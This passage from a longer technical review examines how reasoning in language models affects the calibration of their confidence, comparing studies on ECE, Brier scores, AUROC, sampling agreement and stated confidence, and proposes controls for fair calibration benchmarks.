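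Both teams' main findings can be true, because a reasoning model can be less overconfident than its non-reasoning counterpart and still be overconfident. Yoon and colleagues themselves found this with R1-Distill, which rarely stated a confidence below 55% on TriviaQA. On NonambigQA, where it got about half the questions wrong, its ECE was more than four times as high as on TriviaQA.

### How accuracy drives calibration error

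Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to every answer, whatever the question. Its ECE is the distance between 90% and its accuracy:

| Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| 75% | 0.15 | 0.210 | 0.188 |
| 40% | 0.50 | 0.490 | 0.240 |

In all three rows, the model's confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Yet it looks well calibrated on an easy dataset, and its ECE is ten times as high in the last row as in the first.

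The correlation between accuracy and ECE across these three rows is −0.99. Across their five datasets, Mei and colleagues found correlations of −1 for Gemini, close to −1 for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, and −0.69 for Claude. One would expect strong negative correlations from models whose confidence stays high however hard the questions are. Mei and colleagues treat Claude's weaker correlation as a sign of better calibration, since a calibrated model's ECE should not depend on its accuracy.

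With only five datasets, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of −0.69 runs from about −0.98 to +0.49, which is too wide to support much of a ranking. SimpleQA also has far lower accuracy than the other four datasets, so it largely determines each correlation. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of the errors. A model whose ECE rises from 0.01 on easy questions to 0.03 on hard ones can have a correlation of −1 and still be very well calibrated. Reporting average confidence and accuracy for each dataset would be more informative.

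High accuracy can also hide overconfidence. A model that always states 99% confidence has an ECE of only 0.02 at 97% accuracy, but 0.59 at 40%. Mei and colleagues conclude that saturated benchmarks, on which models are nearly always right, are of little use for measuring calibration, and they call for new ones.

The same effect can make reasoning look better than it is. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on benchmarks that included AIME, a mathematics competition. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got 10% of the AIME questions right and had an ECE of 0.752, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B got 66% right and had an ECE of 0.240. If a model is overconfident in every confidence group, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives about 85% for the first model and 90% for the second. On this calculation, average confidence rose slightly, and ECE fell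 because accuracy rose by 56 percentage points.

The reasoning model's confidence did become better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. AUROC on AIME rose from 0.695 to 0.813, and to 0.928 for Skywork-OR1, which was trained further with reinforcement learning. These figures are imprecise because the two AIME contests have only 60 questions between them, which each model answered five times.

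Applying this calculation to the table from Yoon and colleagues shows whether ECE fell because accuracy rose or because confidence fell. On SuperGPQA mathematics, average confidence works out at about 71% for both models, so nearly all of the fall in ECE came from higher accuracy. On NonambigQA, average confidence fell from about 81% to 69% while accuracy fell slightly, so the improvement in calibration is real. Most of the improvement on the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA is also real, since average confidence fell from about 76% to 65%.

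### Comparing each model with its base rate

A better test compares a model's Brier score with the score it would get by always giving its accuracy $a$, the base rate, as its confidence. That score is $a(1-a)$, the uncertainty part of the Brier score, shown in the last column of the 90% example. A model's confidences are useful as stated only if their Brier score is lower than this. The model that always gives 90% confidence fails the test in all three rows, including the one where its ECE is 0.05.

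Yoon and colleagues did not make this comparison, but they reported the figures needed for it. Counting the duplicated results once, the reasoning models beat their base rates in 19 of 30 settings, and the non-reasoning models in 6 of 24. A few of the 30 are nearly ties. This supports the claim that reasoning models express their confidence better, although they did not beat their base rates in the other 11 settings. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, every reasoning model did worse than its base rate. R1-Distill had a Brier score of 0.305, against 0.240 for always stating 40%, its average accuracy there. A user who knew that average would have done better to rely on it than on the model's stated confidence.

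### Longer reasoning

Mei and colleagues also tested whether more reasoning helps the same model. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which controls how much text a model may generate before answering, and averaged the two models' results. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and cut ECE by 5.5%. On StrategyQA, neither changed much. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose more.

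On average across all the datasets, more reasoning effort improved both accuracy and calibration. Mei and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that models become "even more overconfident with deeper reasoning". In the version published in March 2026, they add that the benchmarks focus on knowledge-intensive tasks, which usefully limits the claim.

The two statements are compatible because a model can become more confident and less overconfident at the same time. If the GPQA changes are in percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, average confidence rose by about 5 points while accuracy rose by 11, so overconfidence fell. On SimpleQA, overconfidence did increase, so confidence must have risen by more than accuracy. This makes sense, because a model that doesn't know an obscure fact can't work it out by thinking longer.

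Mei and colleagues' other evidence is much weaker. They selected the questions that a model answered wrongly at all three effort levels and found that ECE on them rose with effort, by 7% for o3-mini and 2% for Claude. But accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE is the model's average confidence. Even a perfectly calibrated model fails this test, for the same reason that filtering distorts scores on Humanity's Last Exam.

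The rise with effort can also be misleading. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 60% confidence at low effort and gets 600 right. At high effort, it states 80% confidence and gets 800 right, including all of the first 600. It is perfectly calibrated both times, but its ECE on the 200 questions it always gets wrong rises from 0.60 to 0.80. A 7-point rise therefore shows growing overconfidence only if accuracy over the whole set rose by less than 7 points. The full SimpleQA results are better evidence because they include the questions the models got right.

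Higher effort also led to more replies that didn't follow the required format, especially on GPQA. If a benchmark drops those replies, it compares the effort levels on slightly different questions.

Yoon and colleagues also extended reasoning by adding "Wait," to the end of a finished chain so that the model continued, but this did not reliably improve calibration further. They suggest that the quality of the reasoning matters more than its quantity, which fits the results of Mei and colleagues on SimpleQA.

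Zeng and colleagues found that when models set the length of their own reasoning on science questions, longer chains went with lower accuracy and lower confidence, probably because hard questions lead to long chains. This doesn't show that extra reasoning lowers confidence. To measure the effect of extra reasoning, a benchmark has to give the same model the same question at several effort levels.

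### Asking a model to find flaws

Mei and colleagues also gave a completed reasoning chain to a fresh copy of the model and asked for a new confidence in the original answer. A neutral request did not help overall. Asking the model to look for flaws reduced overconfidence in o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, particularly on SimpleQA, but made Claude more overconfident. On one chemistry question, looking for flaws led o3-mini to lower its confidence in a wrong answer from 95% to 75%, while Claude raised its confidence in a different wrong answer from 90% to 95%.

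Asking a model to find flaws in its answers may only lower its confidence in all of them. That would reduce ECE on hard questions even if the model's confidence did not separate correct answers from incorrect ones. On StrategyQA, which was easier for the models, the strictest version of the request slightly increased ECE. Measuring AUROC before and after the request would show whether confidence had become better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

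### Opposite results from the same pair of models

Zeng and colleagues tested two of the models that Yoon and colleagues had used, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and got the opposite result on factual questions. The reasoning model had a higher ECE on SimpleQA (0.702 against 0.623) and on FreshQA (0.483 against 0.438), which asks about current facts and includes questions with false premises. The choice of models can't explain the contradiction, so the questions or the method must.

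Part of the explanation is that the two models answered different questions. Across both datasets, Qwen2.5 declined to answer 2,492 times and R1-Distill only 76 times. Zeng and colleagues calculated ECE only for the questions that a model attempted, so Qwen2.5's ECE excludes many questions it would probably have got wrong. Among the questions that only the 32-billion-parameter reasoning models attempted, fewer than 4% of the answers were right.

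On the questions that both R1-Distill and Qwen2.5 attempted, they were almost equally accurate, at about 17%, but R1-Distill still had the higher ECE (0.640 against 0.591). Skywork-OR1, the version with extra reinforcement learning, had an ECE of 0.600, close to Qwen2.5's. The much larger DeepSeek models showed the opposite pattern. On their shared questions, ECE fell from 0.496 for DeepSeek-V3 to 0.317 for DeepSeek R1, mostly because R1 was less confident. The effect of reasoning on calibration therefore depends on model size and training method, and a result for a small distilled model may not hold for a large one.

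The questions also differ in difficulty. R1-Distill gets 73% of TriviaQA right but only 7% of SimpleQA. Yoon and colleagues found that its stated confidence on TriviaQA was rarely below 55%. If the same is true on SimpleQA, the model can be well calibrated on TriviaQA but not on SimpleQA.

The way the model states its confidence may be just as important. Zeng and colleagues asked for a percentage, as did Mei and colleagues, whereas the main experiment by Yoon and colleagues offered ten labelled classes. When they asked for a plain number instead, the reasoning models' advantage in ECE on NonambigQA mostly disappeared:

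| Model family | ECE without reasoning | ECE with reasoning | AUROC without reasoning | AUROC with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (R1-Distill) | 0.374 | 0.380 | 0.672 | 0.770 |
| GLM-4 | 0.217 | 0.306 | 0.702 | 0.784 |
| EXAONE 3.5 | 0.357 | 0.330 | 0.647 | 0.796 |
| Qwen3 | 0.379 | 0.380 | 0.659 | 0.725 |

Three of the four reasoning models had a higher ECE than their non-reasoning counterparts, although two of the differences are negligible. All four were better at separating right from wrong answers. Yoon and colleagues consider plain numbers a poor way to elicit confidence from a language model, since calibration got worse for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Many users and benchmarks still use this format. Benchmark designers should therefore test more than one format before reporting that reasoning improves calibration.

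### Probability after the chain has settled the answer

A language model gives a probability to each possible next word or word fragment (token) as it writes. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the final answer gives another confidence score, which requires access to the model's internal outputs. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) found in *The Cost of Reasoning* that reasoning usually makes this score less useful.

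Welch and colleagues studied models that take both images and text. In one of their examples, a model has to read a length from a picture. The correct answer is 2 inches, but the model concludes in its chain that the length is 3. When it writes the final answer, "3" is almost certain to come next because the chain already gives that answer. The probability now measures whether the answer agrees with the chain, and the chain may be wrong. They call this implicit answer conditioning.

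Write $x$ for the question and image, $r$ for the chain and $\hat{a}$ for the final answer. The chain changes the answer's probability by

$$\Delta = P(\hat{a} \mid x, r) - P(\hat{a} \mid x).$$

Welch and colleagues argue that $\Delta$ is positive on average and about the same for right and wrong answers, so the chain raises the probabilities without making them more informative. The chain would improve separation if $\Delta$ were large for right answers and small for wrong ones.

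They tested the explanation on OK-VQA, a set of questions about images that require outside knowledge, using 3,900 cases in which the chain mentioned the final answer. They masked every mention of the answer in the chain and recalculated the answer's probability. They used the prediction rejection ratio to measure how well a score ranks answers. The ratio is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one.

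The ratio was 0.498 without a reasoning chain and 0.141 with one. Masking the answer in the chain raised it to 0.475, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The final answers were the same in all three versions with a chain, so accuracy can't explain the differences between them, and the result is good evidence for the mechanism on OK-VQA. The test is harder to interpret on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, because random masking badly damaged the ranking there.

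Reasoning affected other confidence signals differently. The table gives the rejection ratios on MathVista for Qwen3-VL-8B without and with a reasoning chain, and for a version trained to reason.

| | No chain | Chain on request | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64% | 70% | 80% |
| Probability of the final answer | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| Self-report | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.291 |
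| Agreement among ten answers | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

Whether reasoning improves or worsens confidence estimates on this dataset depends on how confidence is measured. In the reasoning-trained model, the answer's probability became almost useless as a measure of confidence, while agreement between repeated answers became much more informative.

The self-report is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether its answer is correct, so it isn't quite the stated confidence that Yoon and Mei used. Welch and colleagues give its ECE for four models with and without a chain. Reasoning improved the self-report's calibration for every model on MathVista and on MMMU-Pro-Vision, an expert-level exam, but worsened it for every model on OK-VQA, where reasoning also lowered accuracy. This resembles the split between reasoning tasks and factual questions in the text-only studies.

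Mei and colleagues measured stated confidence, so implicit answer conditioning can't directly explain the overconfidence they found, though something similar may still affect stated confidence. According to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), a model's stated confidence is a better predictor of whether it will submit its answer or abstain than of whether the answer is right. The result also held for reasoning models.

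### Results for newer models

Results from 2026 tests of newer models are also mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models three times on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise calculation, the exact wording of books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but did not improve further at high effort (0.121).

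ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare these scores with 0.1875, the score of someone who guesses among four options and states 25% each time. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The baseline is too lenient for accurate models, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% right, so always stating that figure would have scored 0.143. Its actual score of 0.103 is 28% better. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, had almost the same Brier score, 0.105, with a reported accuracy of 70.5%. That is about 50% better than the volunteer's own base rate. The Brier scores alone suggest a tie, but the volunteer's confidence was much more informative.

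In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated their confidence before and after solving each problem. The confidence stated afterward was often better. On logic problems, however, Claude's ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472 after reasoning, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. Accuracy can't explain the fall in AUROC, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. So reasoning can make confidence less informative even on problems that require it.

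*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found only minor differences between reasoning models and ordinary ones on short factual questions, including some from TriviaQA. Reasoning models can still be very overconfident on such questions. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), before a later round of training, Qwen3-14B had an ECE of 0.178 on questions like those used in that training and 0.542 on other datasets.

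Two further studies asked models for a range that should contain an unknown number. In *QuantSightBench* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, more reasoning generally made the ranges better calibrated, but GPT-5.1 gained very little. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) reports that reasoning effort had no significant effect on how often the ranges contained the true value. Giving a calibrated range is a different task from stating confidence in a single answer, but these results also suggest that extra reasoning improves calibration unevenly.

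None of these experiments repeats Yoon and colleagues' comparison with matched pairs of newer models, but they make it less likely that the question of whether reasoning improves calibration has a general answer. Reasoning tends to improve the calibration of a model's stated confidence when it helps the model solve the problem or notice a reason for doubt. Past a certain point, more reasoning may make the model more confident without giving it any more knowledge.

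### Controls for a fair comparison

A benchmark that tests the effect of reasoning needs questions at several levels of difficulty, which should not be defined by the tested model's own errors. Exam level and the share of people who solve a question are both good measures of difficulty. Where human results are missing, the benchmark can use the average accuracy of a varied group of other models.

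Grouping questions into difficulty levels by other models' results brings back some of the selection bias of Humanity's Last Exam. On questions that the other models solved, this bias can make a calibrated model look underconfident. The benchmark should therefore keep the easy questions and also report results for the whole set. Within each level, comparing two versions of one model is safer than judging either version's calibration.

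For each level, a benchmark should report the model's accuracy, average confidence, AUROC and Brier score, with the base-rate score $a(1-a)$ for comparison. These figures help distinguish gains in accuracy from gains in the model's ability to judge its answers. On AIME, for instance, they would have shown at once that R1-Distill's average confidence had not fallen. The base rate must come from the same level as the answers, because otherwise a model could beat the base-rate score just by recognizing that some levels are harder than others.

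The benchmark should run the same questions at several reasoning budgets, including no reasoning where possible, and use the same wording each time to ask for the model's confidence. It should score all the questions at every budget, and count unfinished replies and abstentions separately. Otherwise, a model that declines hard questions at one budget but attempts them at another would seem to become less calibrated, as happened with the factual questions in *Thinking Out Loud*.

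Testing a model at several reasoning budgets multiplies the compute needed, but the benchmark doesn't have to run every question at every budget. A random sample from each difficulty level would be enough to show whether confidence rises faster than accuracy as the model reasons longer.

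## Confidence from repeated samples compared with stated confidence

A benchmark that records confidence also has to choose which kind to score, and the choice matters because different kinds fail in different ways. Stated confidence adds only a few words to a run. Measuring agreement between repeated answers requires a new chain of thought for every sample, often thousands of tokens long. Token probabilities and most trained estimators need only one run, but they often require access to a model's internals, which developers of closed models rarely give.

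### Ten identical mistakes

Suppose a model has to work out the original price of a jacket that costs 80 dollars after a 20% discount. The right answer is 100 dollars, but in all ten runs the model adds 20% to 80 and gets 96, so its sampling-based confidence in 96 is 100%. On another question, six of its ten runs give the right answer, so its confidence in that answer is 60%, lower than its confidence in the wrong price for the jacket.

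Sampling more runs does not guarantee that agreement among them is a calibrated measure of confidence. Let $\pi_a$ be the chance that a single run on a question ends in answer $a$. As the number of runs grows, agreement approaches $\max_a \pi_a$, the chance of the model's most common answer. That number is calibrated only if the most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where it has a 70% chance, and likewise for other values.

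Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, gives examples of models agreeing on wrong answers in GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset of GPQA. Participants in a graduate course ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models 50 times per question. In 77% of the cases, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Answers from the smaller GPT-4.1-mini agreed less often but were slightly more accurate. Ding also shuffled the answer options and found that some of the agreement came from their position.

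GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model, but reasoning can make a model more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two sizes of Qwen3 on five benchmarks with reasoning on and off, eight times per question. In all ten comparisons, reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same question were identical. For the larger model on MMLU-Pro, it rose from 59% to 77%. The increase remained when Althoubi compared only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode.

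Reasoning also made errors less common, cutting the average share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right from 37% to 14%. Agreement between answers can therefore become more informative overall with reasoning, as Welch and colleagues found on MathVista, even if the remaining mistakes are more consistent.

### How separation changes with each added run

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with agreement between repeated samples, using the same answers for both. They tested the open reasoning models gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B. Of the 17 tasks, three were in mathematics, eight in other sciences and six in what they call humanities, although these include business and law. Most questions came from MMLU-Pro.

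Each model answered every question ten times and stated a confidence from 1 to 100 each time. Del and colleagues then repeatedly drew one, two, five or eight of the ten runs at random and took the majority answer $\hat{a}$, breaking ties at random. For $K$ runs with answers $a_i$ and stated confidences $c_i$, they calculated

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\#\{i : a_i = \hat{a}\}}{K}, \qquad \text{stated} = \text{average of } c_i \text{ over runs with } a_i = \hat{a},$$

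and a combined score that is the average of the two. If six of eight runs give the same answer with an average stated confidence of 90%, agreement is 75% and the combined score is 82.5%.

The table gives the AUROC, averaged over models and tasks. Agreement between runs can't be measured with only one run, so in that case only stated confidence has a value.

| Subject | Signal | 1 run | 2 runs | 5 runs | 8 runs |
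|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Stated | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| | Agreement | – | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| | Combined | – | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| Other sciences | Stated | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| | Agreement | – | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| | Combined | – | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | Stated | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
| | Agreement | – | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
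| | Combined | – | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

In each of the three groups, combining the two signals after two runs beats either signal alone after eight runs, on average. The same is true in 14 of the 17 individual tasks, all except law, AIME and GPQA. Runs after the second add much less. In the other sciences, each extra run raises the combined AUROC by about 0.4 points (a point is 0.01) between two and five runs, and by about 0.2 points after that.

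Part of the explanation is that two runs can only agree or disagree, so agreement takes just two values and leaves most pairs of answers tied. If both runs agree on a share $x$ of the right answers and a share $y$ of the wrong ones, the AUROC is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(x - y).$$

With $x$ at 95% and $y$ at 60%, this gives only 0.675. Stated confidence breaks the ties, which helps even if it is only moderately informative. Del and colleagues add that the two signals are least correlated with few runs and become more correlated as the number of runs grows. The exact weights hardly matter, as long as both signals are included.

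The headline gain of about 12 points comes from comparing the combined score from two runs with stated confidence from one. On that basis, Del and colleagues report gains of 12.9 points in mathematics and 6.4 in both the other sciences and the humanities. Against stated confidence from the same two runs, the gains are 10.8 points in mathematics, 4.4 in the other sciences and 4.5 in the humanities. This comparison is fairer because both methods use two runs.

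### Mathematics and other subjects

Del and colleagues conclude that combining the signals helps most in mathematics, which they link to the use of mathematical problems in training reasoning models. Most of mathematics' advantage over other subjects at two runs comes from AIME. On AIME, the combined score gains 22.3 points over stated confidence from two runs, compared with 5.8 on GSM8K and 4.4 on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro. Without AIME, the average gain in mathematics is about 5 points, close to the gains in other subjects.

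The study uses only 60 AIME questions, and gpt-oss-20b answered about 96% of them correctly with one run, leaving two or three wrong answers for calculating AUROC. With eight runs, about one wrong answer remains. The reported margins of error account only for which runs were drawn, and would be wider if they also accounted for which questions were chosen.

Even without AIME, extra runs seem to help somewhat more in mathematics than in the other groups. Going from two runs to eight raises the combined AUROC by 3.2 points on MMLU-Pro mathematics and 4.7 on GSM8K, compared with about 2 in the other groups.

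Subjects within a group can also differ widely from the average. With one run, stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.792 in business but only 0.574 in law, little better than chance. In law, agreement does better than stated confidence even with two runs, and with eight it reaches 0.668, compared with 0.594 for stated confidence. Agreement is also ahead on AIME from two runs onward, and it narrowly overtakes stated confidence in physics and engineering at eight. Testing only one signal in a benchmark could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about a whole subject.

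The number of runs also changes the answers. On AIME, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-8B rises from 66% with two runs to 75% with eight, because a majority vote corrects some mistakes. Confidence based on eight runs therefore applies to a different set of answers than confidence based on two, so a benchmark should report accuracy next to the AUROC for each number of runs.

### The wording of the request

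In a separate test on a smaller set of tasks, Del and colleagues compared three ways of asking a model for its confidence. The simplest was to ask how confident it was that its final answer was correct. In mathematics, this gave an AUROC of 0.732, compared with 0.694 for the prompt used in the main experiment. This 3.8-point improvement required no extra runs, whereas adding a second run had improved the AUROC of stated confidence by only about 2 points. In the humanities, the simple prompt was 1.4 points worse than the main one.

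The main prompt would also be unsuitable for measuring calibration. It told the model to rate how certain it felt on a scale where 1 meant a random guess. A random guess on a four-option question is right 25% of the time, so a model that followed the instructions exactly would look underconfident. This doesn't distort AUROC, but a calibration benchmark needs a prompt that asks for a probability.

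The text around a problem can also affect a model's stated confidence. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a model rated its confidence in the same partial solutions lower, on average, when the problem stood alone than when additional material surrounded it. A benchmark therefore needs to hold constant everything the model sees, including any earlier conversation.

### A benchmark of long scientific answers

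Del and colleagues did not measure calibration, partly because agreement, the share of runs that give the most common answer, depends on the number of runs. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers to a question. Its agreement approaches 50% over many runs, but averages 75% over two runs and 62% over ten. The same model would therefore look more overconfident when tested with fewer runs.

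Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, did measure it, with ten runs per prompt. They gave 12 open-weight models, about half of them reasoning models, 250 questions from each of eight sets. Five sets were multiple-choice: MMLU, SciQ, GPQA, and the easy and challenging parts of ARC. The other three were GSM8K and SVAMP, with school arithmetic problems, and SciBench, with university-level science problems. The models wrote 685,000 responses in total.

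Müller and colleagues compared four signals:

- **Answer frequency**, their name for agreement, was the best calibrated. More frequent answers were more often right on both the multiple-choice and the arithmetic questions.
- **Stated confidence** took only a few values, mostly high ones, and had no meaningful relation to accuracy in the models without reasoning training. Some reasoning models did better, particularly the gpt-oss family on GPQA and SciBench.
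- **P(True)** is the probability a model gives to the label "True" when asked whether its answer is true or false. It was often close to 100%, whether or not the answer was right.
- **Claim-conditioned probability** checks whether likely alternatives to each token would change the meaning, then multiplies the results. In long answers it falls towards zero. Even if every token scored 0.99, an answer of 500 tokens would get less than 1%.

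Answer frequency succeeds partly because of the question format. Müller and colleagues had models judge each of the four options separately as correct or incorrect, so that an option's position would not influence them. Repeated runs agree more easily on a verdict than on an answer, and the right verdict for three of the four options is "incorrect". A model that rejected every option in every run would have 100% agreement and 75% accuracy. Answer frequency also did well on the arithmetic questions, which did not have this problem, so the format can't fully explain its success.

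These results do not necessarily contradict those of Del and colleagues, who found stated confidence more informative than agreement at equal numbers of runs. Müller and colleagues compared agreement across ten responses with a confidence stated after a single response. They also included many models without reasoning training, whose stated confidence was the least informative. The two studies are closer on gpt-oss-20b, which both tested. Del and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.781 for its stated confidence on GPQA after one run, and Müller and colleagues found its stated confidence among the better ones.

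In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) suspected that sampling looked better than stated confidence because it used more computation. They studied a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. The model was overconfident when it answered first and then stated its confidence, while a measure based on many sampled answers stayed reliable. When they forced the model to write a long chain of thought before answering, its stated confidence became much more useful, even on simple factual questions. A single long run may therefore provide some of the same information as repeated short runs.

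### A low calibration error without information

Müller and colleagues also warn against judging a signal by ECE alone. When a signal's values are all close together, as with the model that always states 90%, its ECE mostly reflects accuracy. In one of two calibration plots they show from their own results, accuracy clearly rises with confidence. The other plot shows no meaningful relation between accuracy and confidence, yet its ECE is lower and its AUROC only slightly worse.

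They recommend reading ECE together with calibration plots and other scores. The plots should show how many answers fall in each confidence band, because a band with only five answers can look badly miscalibrated by chance. For a benchmark that ranks many models, comparing each signal's Brier score with the model's base rate would catch the same problem without anyone inspecting hundreds of plots.

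The choice of score can also reverse a comparison between confidence signals. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) introduces DINCO, which asks a model how confident it is in its own answer and in several alternatives. If the model is highly confident in answers that can't all be true, DINCO lowers the model's stated confidence, then combines the result with agreement across sampled answers. On SimpleQA with GPT-4.1, DINCO had an ECE of 0.089, against 0.263 for the probability of the answer's tokens. But the token probability had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.800 against 0.786, so DINCO's extra calls did not improve the ranking of answers.

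### Signals that need access to a model's internals

Models already produce token probabilities, but reasoning often makes them less useful, as it did in the tests by Welch and colleagues. Althoubi found that for Qwen3-8B, a higher probability of the final answer was associated with right answers when reasoning was off but with wrong answers when it was on. Müller and colleagues found that gpt-oss and Magistral, a reasoning model from Mistral, put nearly all the probability on one option in multiple-choice questions. DeepSeek R1's distilled versions and Qwen3 did this less, which suggests that the effect depends on how a developer trains its models.

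According to *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026), token probabilities averaged over the whole chain predict correctness in large part because they reflect the chain's length, and shorter chains are more often right. If so, a benchmark should check whether counting tokens predicts correctness equally well.

Stated confidence reflects more than token probabilities. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026) traces it to internal activity that forms just after the answer, before the model writes the number. This activity explains much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities leave unexplained. The experiments covered three open models, including one reasoning model, so closed models may work differently.

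Other methods examine the reasoning as well as the answer. *ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the steps of a single chain support its conclusion. The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary model prompted to reason in steps. A small network uses Llama's internal activity to predict whether the conclusion is right. A second language model, three times as large as Llama, judges each step, and a calibrator adjusts the prediction using those judgments and other features of the chain.

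Yu and colleagues trained the network on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and then tested it on three other datasets. Its AUROC was 0.759 on HotpotQA, 0.751 on StrategyQA, 0.658 on bAbI and 0.625 on MuSiQue. The drop on bAbI and MuSiQue shows how much worse a trained estimator can perform on unfamiliar questions. ECE stayed at or below 0.033 on all four datasets, but they had refitted the calibrator on labelled examples from each new dataset. The low ECE therefore doesn't show that calibration carries over to questions without known answers.

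On HotpotQA, the calibrator that used features of the reasoning chain had a Brier score of 0.049, compared with 0.157 for a standard correction of the same predictions. However, the same judge assessed the steps and graded the answers on this dataset, so some of the improvement may come from the judge's own knowledge, or from mistakes that affect both its step verdicts and its grades. Confidence obtained this way depends on the judge as well as the model, so it would be a poor basis for ranking models by how well they judge their own answers.

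A benchmark that required internal access would exclude the leading closed models. It could still report token probabilities and trained estimators for open models in a separate table.

### Comparing signals at equal cost

The main table should report stated confidence and agreement separately, because both can be measured from a model's text alone. Stated confidence matters most to ordinary users because, as *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) points out, it is the signal they actually have, whatever its faults. Agreement is useful to a company that can afford to run each question several times. A combined score should have its own row but not replace the other two, since a good average could hide worthless stated confidence.

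The comparison should hold the number of tokens fixed rather than the number of calls. In the DINCO paper, each repeated-sampling method got ten calls. That is better than no control, but asking for a confidence in a given answer may take a few tokens, while a new chain of thought takes thousands. With a budget of 20,000 tokens per question, a benchmark could compare one run of 20,000 tokens, two of 10,000 and four of 5,000. In the study by Del and colleagues, agreement between gpt-oss-20b's answers was much less informative with long reasoning than with short reasoning at the same token cost. Several short runs can therefore measure agreement better, even if a long run gives a more accurate answer.

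A benchmark can test several sampling budgets by reusing one pool of runs at each reasoning effort. Del and colleagues got all their results for up to eight runs from one pool of ten. The pool also shows how often a model succeeds in every run, which is a separate score. The benchmark should record the tokens each run used, because settings on hosted models don't always work. Althoubi cites a case in which a provider accepted an instruction to turn reasoning off but ignored it.

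The elicitation prompt has to be the same for every model, fixed before testing and published in full. Since a prompt that suits one model or subject may not suit another, testing a second wording on a random sample of questions would show how much the ranking depends on the wording. The benchmark also needs to publish its formulas, because papers can use different names for the same quantity. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the "self-consistency" score is the average confidence stated in the runs that gave the majority answer. Del and colleagues call the same quantity "verbalized confidence".

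## Reliability tests that run the same task many times

Repeated runs of the same task can provide a confidence and also show whether a model's errors recur. Suppose a model answers 97% of 100 questions correctly on a single run, and is then tested on all of them four times. If it fails the same three questions on every run and never fails the others, it answers 97% of the questions correctly all four times. If it instead has a 3% chance of failing any question, independently on each run, it answers only 0.97⁴ = 88.5% of them correctly all four times, on average.

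A single-run calibration score cannot distinguish these cases. A model that always states 97% confidence has an ECE of 0, an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.029 in both.

Let $p_q$ be the chance that one run gets question $q$ right. Single-run accuracy $a$ is the average of $p_q$ over all questions, and the expected share of questions with four successes is the average of $p_q^4$, which always lies between $a^4$ and $a$. The base-rate Brier score also divides according to where the errors fall:

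$$a(1-a) = \underbrace{\text{variance of } p_q}_{\text{differences between questions}} + \underbrace{\text{average of } p_q(1-p_q)}_{\text{variation between runs}}$$

If the errors always fall on the same three questions, the results don't vary between runs, and a model that can identify those questions could bring its Brier score down to 0. If the errors fall on different questions from run to run, the model would have to detect each error in the run where it happened, because identifying the question wouldn't help.

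### How Princeton tests agents

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by browsing the web or changing a booking. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Princeton University publishes the results on its Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL).

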